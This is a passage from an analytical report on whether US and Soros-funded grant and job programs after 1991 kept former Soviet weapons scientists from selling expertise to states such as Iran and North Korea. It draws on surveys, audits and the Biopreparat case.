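Parachini and colleagues also argued that governments should worry about skilled technicians, retirees and key administrative and support staff as well as scientists. The known cases support this. North Korea recruited from a whole production line because no single designer can build a missile, and Danilenko had left his laboratory more than twenty years before his name came up. Shuster heard that workers from welders to top design engineers had left Yuzhmash, a Ukrainian missile factory whose workforce shrank to a sixth of its size between 2014 and 2017. A union organizer said that over the years former workers had gone to North Korea, Iran and Pakistan, but he gave no names. A rocket scientist who had agreed to talk to Shuster about working in Pyongyang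 changed his mind at the last minute.

### Was the danger exaggerated, or contained?

In 2001 the introduction to Tikhonov's study described the Miass group as the only known attempt of its kind and reported no concrete evidence of other emigration. That was a fair summary at the time. Danilenko's name became public in 2011, and Solomonov made his admission in 2017. It would probably have been wrong to conclude in 2001 that no specialists had sold their skills to North Korea.

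The known cases also came to light in ways that a careful seller could avoid. Domaradskij wrote about himself, and the Miass engineers tried to leave in one large group with their families. Selling knowledge doesn't leave a gap in an inventory, as stealing uranium may. Governments may not help uncover sales either. A UN panel on North Korea asked Russia for the names of any weapons scientists who had passed through on their way to Pyongyang, but got no reply.

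A lack of reported sales proves little. If each sale made from home had a 90 percent chance of staying secret, ten sales would all stay secret about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). The 90 percent figure is invented, but it doesn't seem too high for a few e-mails between specialists.

Even a few hidden sales could still matter a great deal. Kramer estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 senior Russian specialists had worked directly on designing, producing and dismantling nuclear bombs. In the 1999 survey, about 3 percent of nuclear specialists wanted to work abroad and were actively looking. Three percent of the senior group would be 60 to 120 people, most presumably hoping for a job in the West. The number may be lower, because in 1992 the most experienced nuclear specialists were the least interested in leaving. But the North Koreans were trying to staff a missile program with a group of about that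 size or smaller.

The weapons that buyers went on to build are better evidence than a count of known sales. In 1992, the CIA's director said that Iran was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2000 without significant foreign help. In 2011, inspectors still thought only that Iran might be close to being able to develop one. Any help Iran received was not enough to produce a bomb quickly. North Korea's missiles, by contrast, suggest that help from the Miass engineers was effective. Biological weapons are much harder to judge this way, because a state can make them without testing them in public.

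The people who thought the alarm was exaggerated were right that there would be no mass exodus. Western grants can't be the only reason, since most specialists had already stayed through more than two years of poverty and open borders before the first ISTC grants in 1994.

A smaller group of cases supports the view that the danger was real but contained. Domaradskij's offers and the flight to Pyongyang both came before the first grants, so some people were willing to sell their skills when nobody was paying them to do anything else. Tucker cites newspaper reports from 1995 and 1998 that Iran was recruiting former Soviet bioweapons scientists, and as late as 1996 only 4 percent of ISTC projects had involved such scientists. This fits the idea that recruiters did best among scientists the grants had not yet reached, but it could equally reflect the expertise Iran wanted. A test would compare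 scientists who received grants with similar scientists who did not, as Ball and Gerber later tried to do in the survey behind PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*.

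## Did the money change what scientists did?

Western grants probably made some Russian scientists less willing to work for a country of concern, but the direct evidence is a survey of what people said they would do. The best evidence that small payments changed what scientists did comes from a different program, which the financier George Soros set up to save Soviet science.

### The 1996 assessment

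Two years after the ISTC's first grants, a National Research Council committee concluded that the center had met its primary objective. Its members had visited 13 institutes with ISTC projects and met about 100 scientists, fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 12,500 people the center had paid by then. These scientists earned enough to stay in their institutes, so the committee thought they were less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States. The committee found no evidence that ISTC money was supporting military work.

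The center could hardly have failed this test, because every civilian project it funded for weapons scientists met the objective. Talking to recipients can't show whether the scientists would have behaved differently without the money. Some recipients also hoped for more funding. The director of the Institute for Applied Microbiology, which got 10 percent of its funds from the ISTC, told the committee that he wanted more grants.

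Any effect was probably uneven, because the money was spread unevenly. About 50 projects at Arzamas-16 took up half the time of 1,200 scientists, out of a staff of some 20,000. At the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research center in Moscow, the ISTC supplied less than 2 percent of the budget.

The National Research Council committee did not think grants could stop a determined spy. Its report warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, could do damage without emigrating. The committee thought that reducing scientists' incentive to sell their knowledge was a realistic goal, and that the ISTC had been successful at this.

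Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, were less satisfied. They wrote in their PONARS Eurasia memo that they had seen no evidence that the Western programs were effective. They had run a survey to look for such evidence.

### What 600 scientists said they would do

The survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. As far as Ball knew, the survey was the first to systematically compare participants in the American programs with nonparticipants.

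*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reported that one-fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, but it judged the assistance programs a success overall. Ball had explained why in a December 2004 lecture at the Kennan Institute. She said that 21 percent of the scientists would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, but that the share was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among the others.

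These figures are not quite consistent. If half the sample had grants, 12 percent and 25 percent average to 18.5 percent. For the total to be 21 percent, either the figure for scientists without grants was nearer 30 percent or the figure for recipients was nearer 17 percent. The true gap could therefore be as small as 8 points or as large as 18. With about 300 people in each group, even an 8-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, colleagues at the same institute may give similar answers, which would make the sample less informative than its size suggests.

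Women, older scientists, and people who lived in or near Moscow were less likely to consider such a move. Scientists who had worked on weapons-related research were neither more nor less likely to consider it than those who had not, which suggests that the reason to pay them first was that their knowledge was more dangerous.

Most respondents said they felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, and a majority approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Sixty-one percent agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more nonmilitary work. But this is an opinion about Russian scientists in general, and it does not show how many respondents had changed their own work.

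### Other explanations for the gap

Reviewers awarded Western grants to the proposals they liked, not at random, and scientists who win foreign grants probably have more contacts and better prospects in the West. They would have less reason to consider going to Tehran even without a grant. Moscow scientists also had better access to foreign money, and the simple percentages don't account for their being less interested in leaving for these countries anyway.

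One of Ball's comparisons makes this explanation less convincing. Recipients of Western grants were also less likely to consider a move than scientists with only Russian grants, who had likewise shown that they could win research money. But Russian and foreign reviewers may have had different criteria. Scientists who sought Western grants and were turned down would be a better comparison group, but there were only about 70 of them, and the 25 percent figure combines them with the much larger group who never applied.

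Most people who said they would consider a move were probably a long way from making one. If 21 percent of Russia's estimated 10,000 to 20,000 core weapons specialists had really been ready to go, recruiters could have chosen from roughly 2,000 to 4,000 people, and it would be very hard to explain why only a handful of cases are known. Like Tikhonov's surveys, this one asked about moving abroad and so missed sales made from home.

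The State Department's ISTC program paid for the survey to evaluate its own work, so it had an interest in the results, though that does not make them wrong. If respondents knew who was paying, those with grants also had a reason to give the reassuring answer.

The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, including the nuclear weapons laboratories at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, so they surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. A bomb designer in a closed city had fewer outside contacts than a biologist in an ordinary institute and more reason to fear the security services, so it is hard to say whether a grant would have affected him more or less strongly.

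Even if the grants caused the whole gap, a recruiter who needed only a few people could still have found them. Suppose the recruiter approached ten scientists at random and everyone who said yes in the survey meant it. The chance of finding at least one willing person would be 94 percent among scientists without grants and 72 percent among grant recipients. The grants would make recruiting a whole team noticeably harder, but one person might be enough to do serious harm.

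### Soros's $500 grants

In December 1992 Soros announced that he would spend $100 million over two years on scientists in the former Soviet Union, and created the International Science Foundation to do it. The foundation's first program gave more than 26,000 researchers $500 each in 1993. This was about a year's pay for a scientist, according to *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011). The average Russian wage was around $26 a month. Scientists in some republics had been earning $7 a month, so the grant was worth nearly six years' pay to them.

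Soros wanted the money to arrive quickly, and it took only four months from announcement to payment. The foundation had no time to judge proposals, so it set simple conditions. Applicants needed at least three articles in qualifying journals between 1988 and early 1993. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992, and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Every applicant who met these conditions got the $500, and nobody checked afterwards how they used their time.

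The rule gave Ganguli, an economist, much better evidence of cause and effect than the survey could. For example, two Moscow physicists of about the same age might have worked on similar problems. If one published an article in 1988 and two more in 1992, she qualified. If the other published one in 1987 and two more in 1992, he did not. They would differ mainly in when a journal happened to print one article. The 1987 and 1988 articles were in print years before Soros announced the grants, so neither physicist could have timed them to qualify. If scientists just above the cutoff later did better than those just below it, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

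The comparison was less clean because many eligible scientists never applied, and because the foundation had destroyed the original applications, which forced Ganguli to match names from recipient lists to records in a journal database. Just above the cutoff, 26 percent of scientists appeared as recipients, compared with 11 percent just below it, where some of the matches were probably errors. Eligibility therefore raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points.

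Scientists just above the cutoff published about 0.4 more articles each between 1994 and 1997 than those just below it. Only 15 in 100 of them had a grant because of the cutoff, so to estimate the effect of receiving one, Ganguli attributed the whole difference to those 15. That gives more than 2.5 extra articles per grant. A fuller calculation that allowed for the length of each scientist's career reduced the estimate to 1.9.

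Ganguli also tested for effects where there should have been none. Scientists with a fourth article qualified for a grant whether their earliest article appeared in 1987 or 1988, and there was no jump in later publishing between the two groups. Ganguli also found no jump when testing an imaginary grant program set ten years earlier.

### More articles and longer careers

The table gives the main estimates. "Still publishing" means a scientist published at least one article in the period, which is how Ganguli measured staying in science. "Emigrated" means a scientist who was still publishing did so from a foreign address. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

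| | Scientists just below the cutoff | Effect of a grant | Effect outside Moscow | Effect in Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.7* |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9* | +3.6* | +1.4* |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points* | +38 points | −54 points* |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +62 points* | −5 points* |
| Emigrated after 1993 | 10% | −12 points* | +4 points* | −32 points |

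A grant more than doubled the number of articles a scientist published in the four years after the payment. Ganguli estimated that Soros paid about $100 for each additional article. Scientists near the cutoff had modest publication records and had typically published their first article about 17 years before the grant. The results provide little evidence about the most productive scientists, who were far from the cutoff.

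The single payment in 1993 had its clearest effect on careers five to nine years later. To explain the delay, Ganguli suggested that the money could have helped people through the worst period and preserved their ties with other researchers until conditions improved. A foreign grant may also have been a sign that more funding would follow. One chemist wrote to Soros in August 1993 that the $500 offered "a possibility to survive at least during a year in science".

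The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their direction. If half the scientists outside Moscow would have kept publishing anyway, a rise of 62 percentage points would take the share above 100 percent. The scientists whose grants depended on the cutoff may have started from a lower level than their colleagues, but sparse data also often produce estimates like this. In Ganguli's more cautious comparison of 929 scientists within a year of the cutoff, eligibility raised publishing by about 20 percent a year, or 37 percent outside Moscow. Those figures probably understate the effect of the grant itself, since they include eligible scientists who did not receive one. Even the 20 percent estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

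### Emigration

In economic theory, a cash grant could either raise or lower emigration. A scientist could spend $500 on food and stay, or on a visa and a plane ticket and leave. Across the whole sample, Ganguli found no clear effect. In Moscow, however, a grant appeared to cut emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing. Leaving was easier from Moscow, which had the embassies and the main international airport, so a grant could prevent more departures there.

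This is too little evidence to base a policy on. Only about 10 percent of the scientists just below the cutoff emigrated, so emigration could have fallen by 32 points only if Muscovites whose grants depended on the cutoff were much more likely than that to leave. Ganguli could also detect emigration only when a scientist published from abroad, so a physicist who joined a secret laboratory in Tehran would have looked the same in the database as one who had left science.

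The foundation also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams, chosen because their leaders had published in the most frequently cited journals. Each leader had to share the money with the team. There were too few teams to compare people on either side of a cutoff, so Ganguli matched each leader with a similar scientist who had received only the $500. Leaders with the team grant published about 8 percent more, and their emigration rate was 5.7 percentage points higher. Ganguli thought the most likely reason for the higher emigration was that productive leaders remained attractive to foreign employers, but considered the question unsettled.

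The team grants may also have helped younger colleagues for a time. Ganguli did not have the team members' names, so the study used 456 junior co-authors instead. Those whose leader had a team grant were 12 percentage points more likely to be publishing in 1994–1997, but the difference disappeared afterwards.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the version published in an economics journal, kept the main results. By its count, more than 28,000 scientists received grants. The grants more than doubled publishing for people near the cutoff, kept scientists in research and had long-lasting effects. The abstract of the 2011 draft also said that a small amount of funding could affect brain drain, but the published abstract does not mention emigration. The findings on publishing and careers are much stronger than the finding on emigration.

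### Why small grants could work on weapons specialists

Ganguli studied basic researchers who published in open journals, where much of weapons specialists' work never appeared. The two programs also had different aims. Soros wanted scientists to stay in science, so a physicist who left for a bank was a loss. For a program meant to prevent the sale of weapons skills, the same physicist might be a success, because a good bank salary also removes much of the temptation to work for Iran. Keeping people in research helps such a program only if they would otherwise have sold those skills.

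The effect of very low pay probably does carry over. According to another PONARS Eurasia memo, nuclear physicists looked for work as tram operators and went on hunger strike. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself after his staff had gone more than five months without wages. Even a modest grant could determine whether someone stayed in a laboratory. In 1999 the average ISTC participant earned $1,270 from the center, which was more than two years' wages for most employees in the nuclear cities that Tikhonov surveyed.

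The grants were too small to outbid foreign buyers. At the highest salary Iran reportedly offered, one month in Tehran would have paid about four times as much as a year of ISTC projects. But most specialists did not want to live in Iran, and many who considered it were presumably trying to get out of poverty. A grant that covered food and let them keep working in their own field could remove that pressure for a small fraction of the Iranian salary. It would do much less to deter someone who wanted to be rich or had already decided to sell.

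The difference between Moscow and the rest of the former Soviet Union fits this explanation. Prices and wages were higher in Moscow, and scientists there had more alternatives in business and other grant programs. Ganguli found no clear effect of the $500 grant on whether they stayed in science, but outside the capital it appears to have kept many people in research. Studies of research grants in rich countries have generally found very small effects, and Ganguli attributes the large effect of Soros's money to how little funding there was for so many trained scientists. A grant of fixed size should therefore lose much of its influence as salaries recover, even if the specialist's knowledge is still dangerous.

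## Did the programs reach the right people and create lasting jobs?

A permanent civilian job can keep a specialist away from weapons for good, while a grant helps only until it runs out. The US Departments of Defense and Energy ran programs to create such jobs, but the programs produced a few thousand at most, and auditors could not confirm many of those. In the projects auditors checked most closely, more than half of the participants had never claimed any weapons experience.

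### Converting factories

The Defense Department tried to turn Russian weapons factories over to civilian production, with American companies as partners. It chose the partners under its usual purchasing rules, which favored the lowest bidder. Sharon Weiner points out in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* that the lowest bidder might have no experience of defense conversion or of Russia. Many projects failed. Russian managers had expected high-technology work and often got simple consumer goods instead. One scientist compared this to asking nuclear weapons scientists at Los Alamos to make baby diapers.

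Most of the institutes that wanted to convert made conventional weapons, so even a successful conversion would have done little to stop the spread of nuclear or biological skills. This made Congress doubt the value of the work. Of the department's two programs, the conversion projects and a separate Defense Enterprise Fund, one ended in the mid-1990s and the other closed later, after large budget cuts.

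### Finding American partners

The Energy Department started Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) in 1994. Its first projects paired American national laboratories with weapons institutes, which was a quick way to reach scientists. Later projects also needed an American company, which had to match the department's contribution with cash, staff time or equipment. The company would help turn a Russian invention into a product, and sales were supposed to pay for permanent jobs. GAO reported that by 2007 the department had spent about $309 million and said it had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 people.

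The plan depended on the company staying interested. In one project, on banks of chemical compounds for industry, a larger firm bought the American partner and lost interest. The work sat idle for three or four years and finished eight years after it began. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes that the auditors visited or interviewed also said they had been paid between three months and a year late.

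### Jobs in the closed cities

In September 1998 the United States and Russia agreed on the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which was meant to create civilian jobs in the closed cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex. Russian officials said the cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. The Energy Department began with three cities, including Sarov (the former Arzamas-16) and Snezhinsk.

GAO found that the initiative employed about 370 people by the end of 2000, mostly part-time. About 40 percent of the work was at a computing center in Sarov, whose part-time staff also held salaried jobs at the weapons institute. The department had spent 70 percent of the first $15.9 million in the United States, mainly at its own laboratories.

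About half of the projects were not designed to employ weapons scientists. They paid for school exchanges, medical equipment and small business loans, with the loans going mostly to shops and other retailers. The department argued that better living conditions would attract investors, but none of the industry officials the auditors interviewed said this would make them more likely to invest. Investors cared more about access, which visitors had to request at least 45 days ahead. The department listed 25 refusals since 1999.

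Local politics also interfered. In Zheleznogorsk, the third city, an American laboratory wanted to test whether canola would grow nearby. The mayor preferred barley, which could also be made into beer and vodka and bring in tax revenue. The department canceled the project after spending about $114,000.

There were some successes. In Snezhinsk, six employees left the weapons institute to start a company selling bar-code equipment, with help from the initiative. This was full redirection, a permanent move out of weapons work, but it involved only six people. The most successful employer the auditors saw was an American computer company in Sarov, which had hired about 100 former weapons scientists without US government help. Jobs were possible in the closed cities when a company wanted the scientists' skills, but creating that demand with public money was much harder.

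Weiner objects that the auditors investigated the initiative twice in its first few years, before anyone could reasonably expect significant results. The initiative also never received the money its managers had hoped for, at one point up to $600 million over five years. The managers later concentrated on a few key projects, which failed. The agreement with Russia then expired, and the initiative ended in September 2006.

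### Who received the money?

IPP had accounting problems from the start. GAO reviewed 79 of its projects in 1999 and found that the department had spent 63 percent of the money in the United States. *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists*, a hostile article by Waller, quotes the auditors' finding that neither the department nor its laboratories asked the institutes for receipts. Congress responded by limiting the laboratories to 35 percent of the program's funds. It also barred IPP from supplementing the income of scientists who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to carry them.

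When the auditors reviewed IPP again in 2007, they chose 207 of its 929 projects and found usable payment records for 97 of them, covering 6,453 people. Of these people, 3,472, or 54 percent, had not claimed any weapons experience on their payment forms. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants, or about $2,900 each, compared with about $5,000 each for those who did claim experience. Weapons specialists therefore received a somewhat larger share of the money than the headcount suggests.

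The department's rules required at least 60 percent of a project's participants to have relevant experience from before 1991. Of the 97 projects, 58 fell short. Some laboratory officials thought the minimum was 50 percent, and one did not know there was a minimum. The auditors also counted 972 participants born in 1970 or later, who were at most 21 when the Soviet Union broke up.

Participants' backgrounds were hard to check. The Russian government refused to provide résumés, and three laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their past. Staff lists also changed after approval. One project listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152. A laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms supported former bioweapons scientists, but the Russian project leader told the auditors that neither he nor his institute had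 ever worked on bioweapons. The department canceled the project the same month.

The Energy Department replied that its financial information on all IPP projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and that these participants had received most of the money. It also gave little weight to what institute staff said when foreigners asked about weapons. GAO answered that it had used payment records, not interviews, and doubted that the department had had time to analyze all its records properly.

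The department had a point, because the payment records also relied on what people declared about themselves, and a bomb designer might not want to disclose his past to foreigners. The auditors had also chosen their projects by judgment instead of at random, and they warned against applying the results to the whole program. Both sides could be right, because people with weapons experience would be a majority overall if they made up about 52 percent of the participants outside the 97 projects. But a bare majority would be a poor result for a program that Congress had told to pay only weapons specialists.

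### How far the science centers reached

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that American-funded projects at the two science centers, the ISTC and the STCU, had employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists by the end of 2000. Estimates of the number of such scientists in 1991 ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the United States had reached between 12 and 32 percent of them. All the funders together had reached about 21,000. The State Department thought this was about half of the total, but it had only anecdotal evidence for this.

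Lack of money explains part of the gap. Before a board meeting in March 2001, the department found that 92 proposals to the Moscow center met its criteria, but it funded only 31 of them. Lack of access was probably a greater obstacle to reaching the most dangerous specialists. Four biological institutes under Russia's defense ministry had never submitted a proposal, so the department could not reach their senior scientists.

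The scientists the program did reach spent little time on its projects. In 2000, three-quarters of them worked 100 days or less on American-funded research, and nearly half worked 50 days or less. Auditors could check that a scientist had done the work he charged for, but the agreements gave them no right to ask what he did for the rest of the year. The State Department replied that tracking this would be impractical. That is probably true, but a scientist could therefore have sold his skills on his other working days without the program's staff noticing.

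### Counting the jobs

The Energy Department credited IPP with creating 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. Even if all of them were real, the program spent about $111,000 per job, though its spending also paid for short-term research. The count came from an annual survey of American companies and foreign institutes, and nobody checked their answers. One company official calculated his figure by dividing what his firm spent at the institutes by the average salary of the Russian engineers in its Moscow office.

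The auditors managed to review 48 of the 50 projects behind the total but could not confirm many of the jobs. The table shows three of the cases.

| Work | Jobs claimed | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Radioisotopes, at the Institute of Nuclear Research | 350 | No more than 160 at the institute, mostly part-time |
| Thorium reactor fuel, at the Kurchatov Institute and others | 510 | A separate Energy Department contract had paid for over 400; no more than 12 people remained |
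| Two projects with one American company | 250 | At one of the two institutes, production had not started |

The first two cases make up almost a third of the 2,790 jobs. The department disputed the first, saying that GAO's auditors had declined an offer of further documents, including some on jobs at partner institutes, and that it had since confirmed the original figure. GAO said the department had never shared that confirmation. Some of the missing 190 jobs may have existed at those institutes. The thorium case is clearer, because a government contract is not private employment and most of the work ended when the contract did.

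Another 898 of the 2,790 jobs across all the projects were part-time. The department argued that what mattered was whether a former weapons scientist was employed in civilian work, and that no rule required him to leave his institute. That standard would be reasonable if the program only aimed to raise incomes, but it is weak for redirection because a scientist with a part-time civilian job may spend the rest of the week on weapons research.

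### Why the agencies settled for short projects

Weiner argues that the agencies drifted from redirection to engagement because short projects were easier to arrange and count than permanent jobs. A research project needs little more than a willing institute and a sponsor, while a permanent job needs a product, customers and an investor, and Russia had little experience with any of these. Officials who had to persuade a skeptical Congress could report that they had engaged tens of thousands of specialists, but had created at most a few thousand jobs. According to Weiner, neither IPP nor the science centers kept an accurate record of the jobs or checked how many still existed several years later.

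This also affected whom the programs paid. Redirection was meant for older Soviet specialists who had lost much of their income and lacked the skills to find private work. But younger scientists were often better suited to short research projects, and they were happy to take temporary work while keeping their careers in the weapons complex. Weiner thinks these younger scientists were unlikely to sell their skills, because they had secure jobs.

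The 2007 audit partly supports her. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes said IPP helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The Energy Department replied that projects sometimes needed young people to succeed, and that successful projects attracted the older specialists. Officials at the Livermore weapons laboratory added that older scientists can pass weapons knowledge to younger ones.

Youth explains only part of the poor targeting, though. Even if none of the 972 younger participants had claimed weapons experience, they would make up only 28 percent of those who claimed none. Ball and Gerber's survey also found no sign that older specialists were more willing to sell.

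In Weiner's account, the agencies' habits made things worse. State Department officials were used to keeping foreign partners happy, so they looked for projects that every funder could accept, whether or not those projects might create jobs. At the Energy Department, the national laboratories had a large say in where IPP's money went. The smaller laboratories complained that the "three gorillas" (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) pushed for big projects that were unlikely to create jobs.

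The programs never developed a joint list of the specialists they wanted to reach, except for some biological weapons staff, so two agencies could pay the same scientist for the same work. Agencies also asked separately to visit the same secret sites, which made some Russian officials suspect that the Americans had come to spy.

Better management would probably have improved the targeting and the records, but it's less clear that it would have produced many more jobs, given the state of the Russian economy and how hard the closed cities were to reach.

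### When to stop paying

The Energy Department had no rule for deciding when a scientist, an institute or a country no longer needed IPP. Its targets were to engage 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to create private jobs for 11,000 by 2019. These came from a 1991 estimate that 60,000 specialists were at risk. The department accepted in 2006 that the number had fallen to about 35,000, but it kept the old targets.

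By then many institutes had recovered. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said they paid salaries regularly and saw little danger of their scientists going to a country of concern. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told the auditors that IPP was no longer relevant. The auditors also described a Ukrainian institute that had a marble foyer and a fine art collection after a $500,000 renovation. The Energy Department pointed out that a former scientist who had succeeded in the West had paid for the renovation, so it was weak evidence of the institute's own finances.

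The State Department ended an institute's science center funding by "graduating" it, after considering factors such as whether it paid salaries on time and could attract money from elsewhere. But the Energy Department was supporting 35 IPP projects at 17 institutes that had already graduated. One of them, the Kurchatov Institute, graduated in fiscal year 2003 and then received six new IPP projects, some through a related company.

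Energy Department officials agreed that the danger of mass emigration had passed, but they argued for continuing the program because they worried that a foreign government might still recruit particular people. A solvent institute can still employ a designer with debts or a grudge. However, this argument could justify paying every institute indefinitely, and general research grants are a poor way to find the few people at risk. A usable exit rule would need separate tests for institutes and individuals. GAO recommended criteria for both, and for whole countries.

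The department at first rejected the call to reassess IPP, but reviewed the program in 2008. According to GAO, it decided to phase out more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes by 2010, and its intelligence office began checking the lists of participants. IPP had by then expanded to Iraq and Libya and been renamed Global Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. In 2011 the program had not met its job targets, its work in the former Soviet Union was winding down, and the department was still considering what the program should do next.

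### People paid, jobs created and sales prevented

Much of the disagreement over these programs came from treating three measures as one: the number of participants, the jobs created, and the sales of weapons expertise prevented. Suppose a weapons physicist works 50 days on a research grant, then finds a job at a bank by himself. The program counts him as a participant, but it has created no job, and if he would never have sold his skills anyway, it has prevented no sale. Now suppose a colleague turns down an Iranian offer because the same small grant keeps her in research. The program also counts her as one participant, although in her case it has done what it was set up to do.

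Job counts can also overstate or understate how much a program reduced the danger. A permanent civilian job makes a specialist less likely to sell weapons expertise if it replaces desperate poverty, but it may make no difference if it goes to a young engineer with good prospects. A program that creates no jobs could still prevent sales by getting people through a few bad years. The failure to create many jobs therefore doesn't show that the grants failed to reduce the danger, but it does show that the agencies had little evidence for their claim to have moved specialists permanently out of weapons work.

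Agencies could not count the sales of expertise they prevented, but they could have measured more than attendance. *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, a 2004 government assessment that rated the State Department's program "moderately effective", suggested regular surveys of scientists' attitudes to selling their expertise. Surveying the same scientists before and after a grant would have given managers some idea of whether the grants were working.

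The Energy Department, by contrast, dropped the counts of scientists and jobs from its budget request for 2010. The only measure left was the share of funding that came from outside the US government, which shows whether companies and other governments thought the research was worth paying for, but not whether the scientists had weapons skills or had become less likely to sell them.

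## Can paying specialists stop a government's own covert program?

Paying specialists is unlikely to stop a government determined to run a covert program. The Soviet Union built the world's largest biological weapons program with scientists who had secure jobs, and many of them had little idea at first that they would be working on weapons. Payments can still help in a more limited way by giving foreigners a reason to visit laboratories that used to be closed.

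### The argument and its premises

The argument that payments could stop a covert program has three premises:

1. A covert program needs specialists, who are scarce.
2. Specialists with good civilian work will not join it.
3. The government cannot override their choice with orders, higher pay or deception.

If all of these are true, a foreign funder can leave a covert program without staff by giving the specialists something better to do.

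Weapons specialists are scarce, at least in the short run, but a small covert program would need so few of them that payments would have to reach nearly everyone who was qualified. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons enterprise, had only about 9,000 scientists and engineers, according to Tucker's article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) gives an ISTC official's estimate that as many as 5,000 senior scientists from the Soviet program could still pose a serious risk. American-funded ISTC projects had included about 745 of them, or 15 percent. Other countries' grants reached some of the rest, but a government that wanted a secret team of 200 would still have had thousands of people to choose from.

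A government can also train new specialists. Soviet recruiters offered top graduates of medical and scientific schools further study at the country's best universities. A shortage of specialists might therefore delay a program by years without preventing it.

It is less clear that people with good civilian work would refuse to join. Ball and Gerber's survey asked scientists about moving to countries such as Iran, so it is weak evidence of whether they would do secret work for Russia. Many of the barriers that discouraged sales abroad disappear when the employer is the scientist's own government. He can stay with his family, the security services are on his side, and he may consider the work patriotic. Mark Kramer reported in his chapter of Sokolski and Riisager that most nuclear and aerospace specialists who wanted to stay in Russia were hostile to the West or at least mistrusted it. A specialist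 could also accept a foreign grant and do weapons work on his other days.

### Why Biopreparat is a hard case

The Soviet Union created Biopreparat in 1973, the year after it signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet leaders reportedly doubted that other countries would give up their own programs, and a prominent molecular biologist persuaded them that genetically altered germs would give the Soviet Union an advantage. According to *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, a 2002 Congressional Research Service report, Biopreparat's real work was reportedly hidden even from many high-ranking officials.

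The Soviet state used all three methods described in the last premise. *Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson 1999), drawing on interviews with former participants and ISTC staff in Moscow, reports that people at the weapons institutes earned about 25 percent more than the average Soviet worker, and those who handled dangerous germs earned roughly double. They also got subsidized housing and long holidays at exclusive resorts.

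Deception was at least as important. Two former bioweapons scientists told Smithson that they had arrived for their first day not knowing they would work with dangerous germs. One was shocked to see the hermetically sealed doors of a high-security laboratory. The director of a biological institute said it had taken him about two years to realize that his research was part of a weapons program. After officials told him, the KGB forbade him to attend scientific conferences abroad.

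Scientists could refuse to work at such an institute or leave one, but doing so hurt their careers. Some presumably did refuse, and the program still found enough staff.

These are a few recollections from people who had good reason to play down what they knew. But the basic claim is plausible, since a program that could deceive senior officials could probably deceive a new graduate too.

Biopreparat is strong evidence against the third premise. A scientist can't refuse weapons work that he believes is vaccine research, however good his other options are. The program also didn't depend on unemployment or low pay. A foreign funder looking for displaced specialists in Moscow in 1980 would have taken Biopreparat's staff for people who already had good civilian jobs at a pharmaceutical enterprise.

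The Soviet Union controlled travel, careers and the press more tightly than most states do. A government would find it harder to deceive thousands of people for years where scientists can change employers freely and talk to reporters. A small program would be easier to hide, and the government might not need to deceive the staff if they agreed with the program's purpose.

Individual defectors did help expose the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, after Biopreparat had operated for 16 years. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, defected to the United States in 1992. In 1979 anthrax had escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people, but the United States did not confirm the link to the weapons program until 1992. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program that year and promised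 to end it, but some in the military reportedly continued it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Staying in Russia or leaving

Preventing sales abroad and depriving a covert program of staff can require opposite policies. The grants helped specialists stay in Russia, but Kramer argued that the only reliable way to force deep cuts in Russia's weapons complexes was to move their most important researchers to the West permanently.

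Congress took a small step in this direction in October 1992 with the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which let up to 750 former Soviet weapons scientists apply for permanent residence in the United States without a job offer. Russian politicians accused Washington of trying to "open the floodgates", although 750 people were about 1 percent of the specialists who worried Western governments most. The offer lapsed in 1996.

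Kramer thought larger-scale emigration was desirable but unrealistic, because Russia would block it and the United States could never be sure that the best weapons scientists had not secretly stayed behind. A state that can block emigration can therefore keep the staff it needs, even if foreigners offer them a better life elsewhere.

### Did the grants subsidize weapons work?

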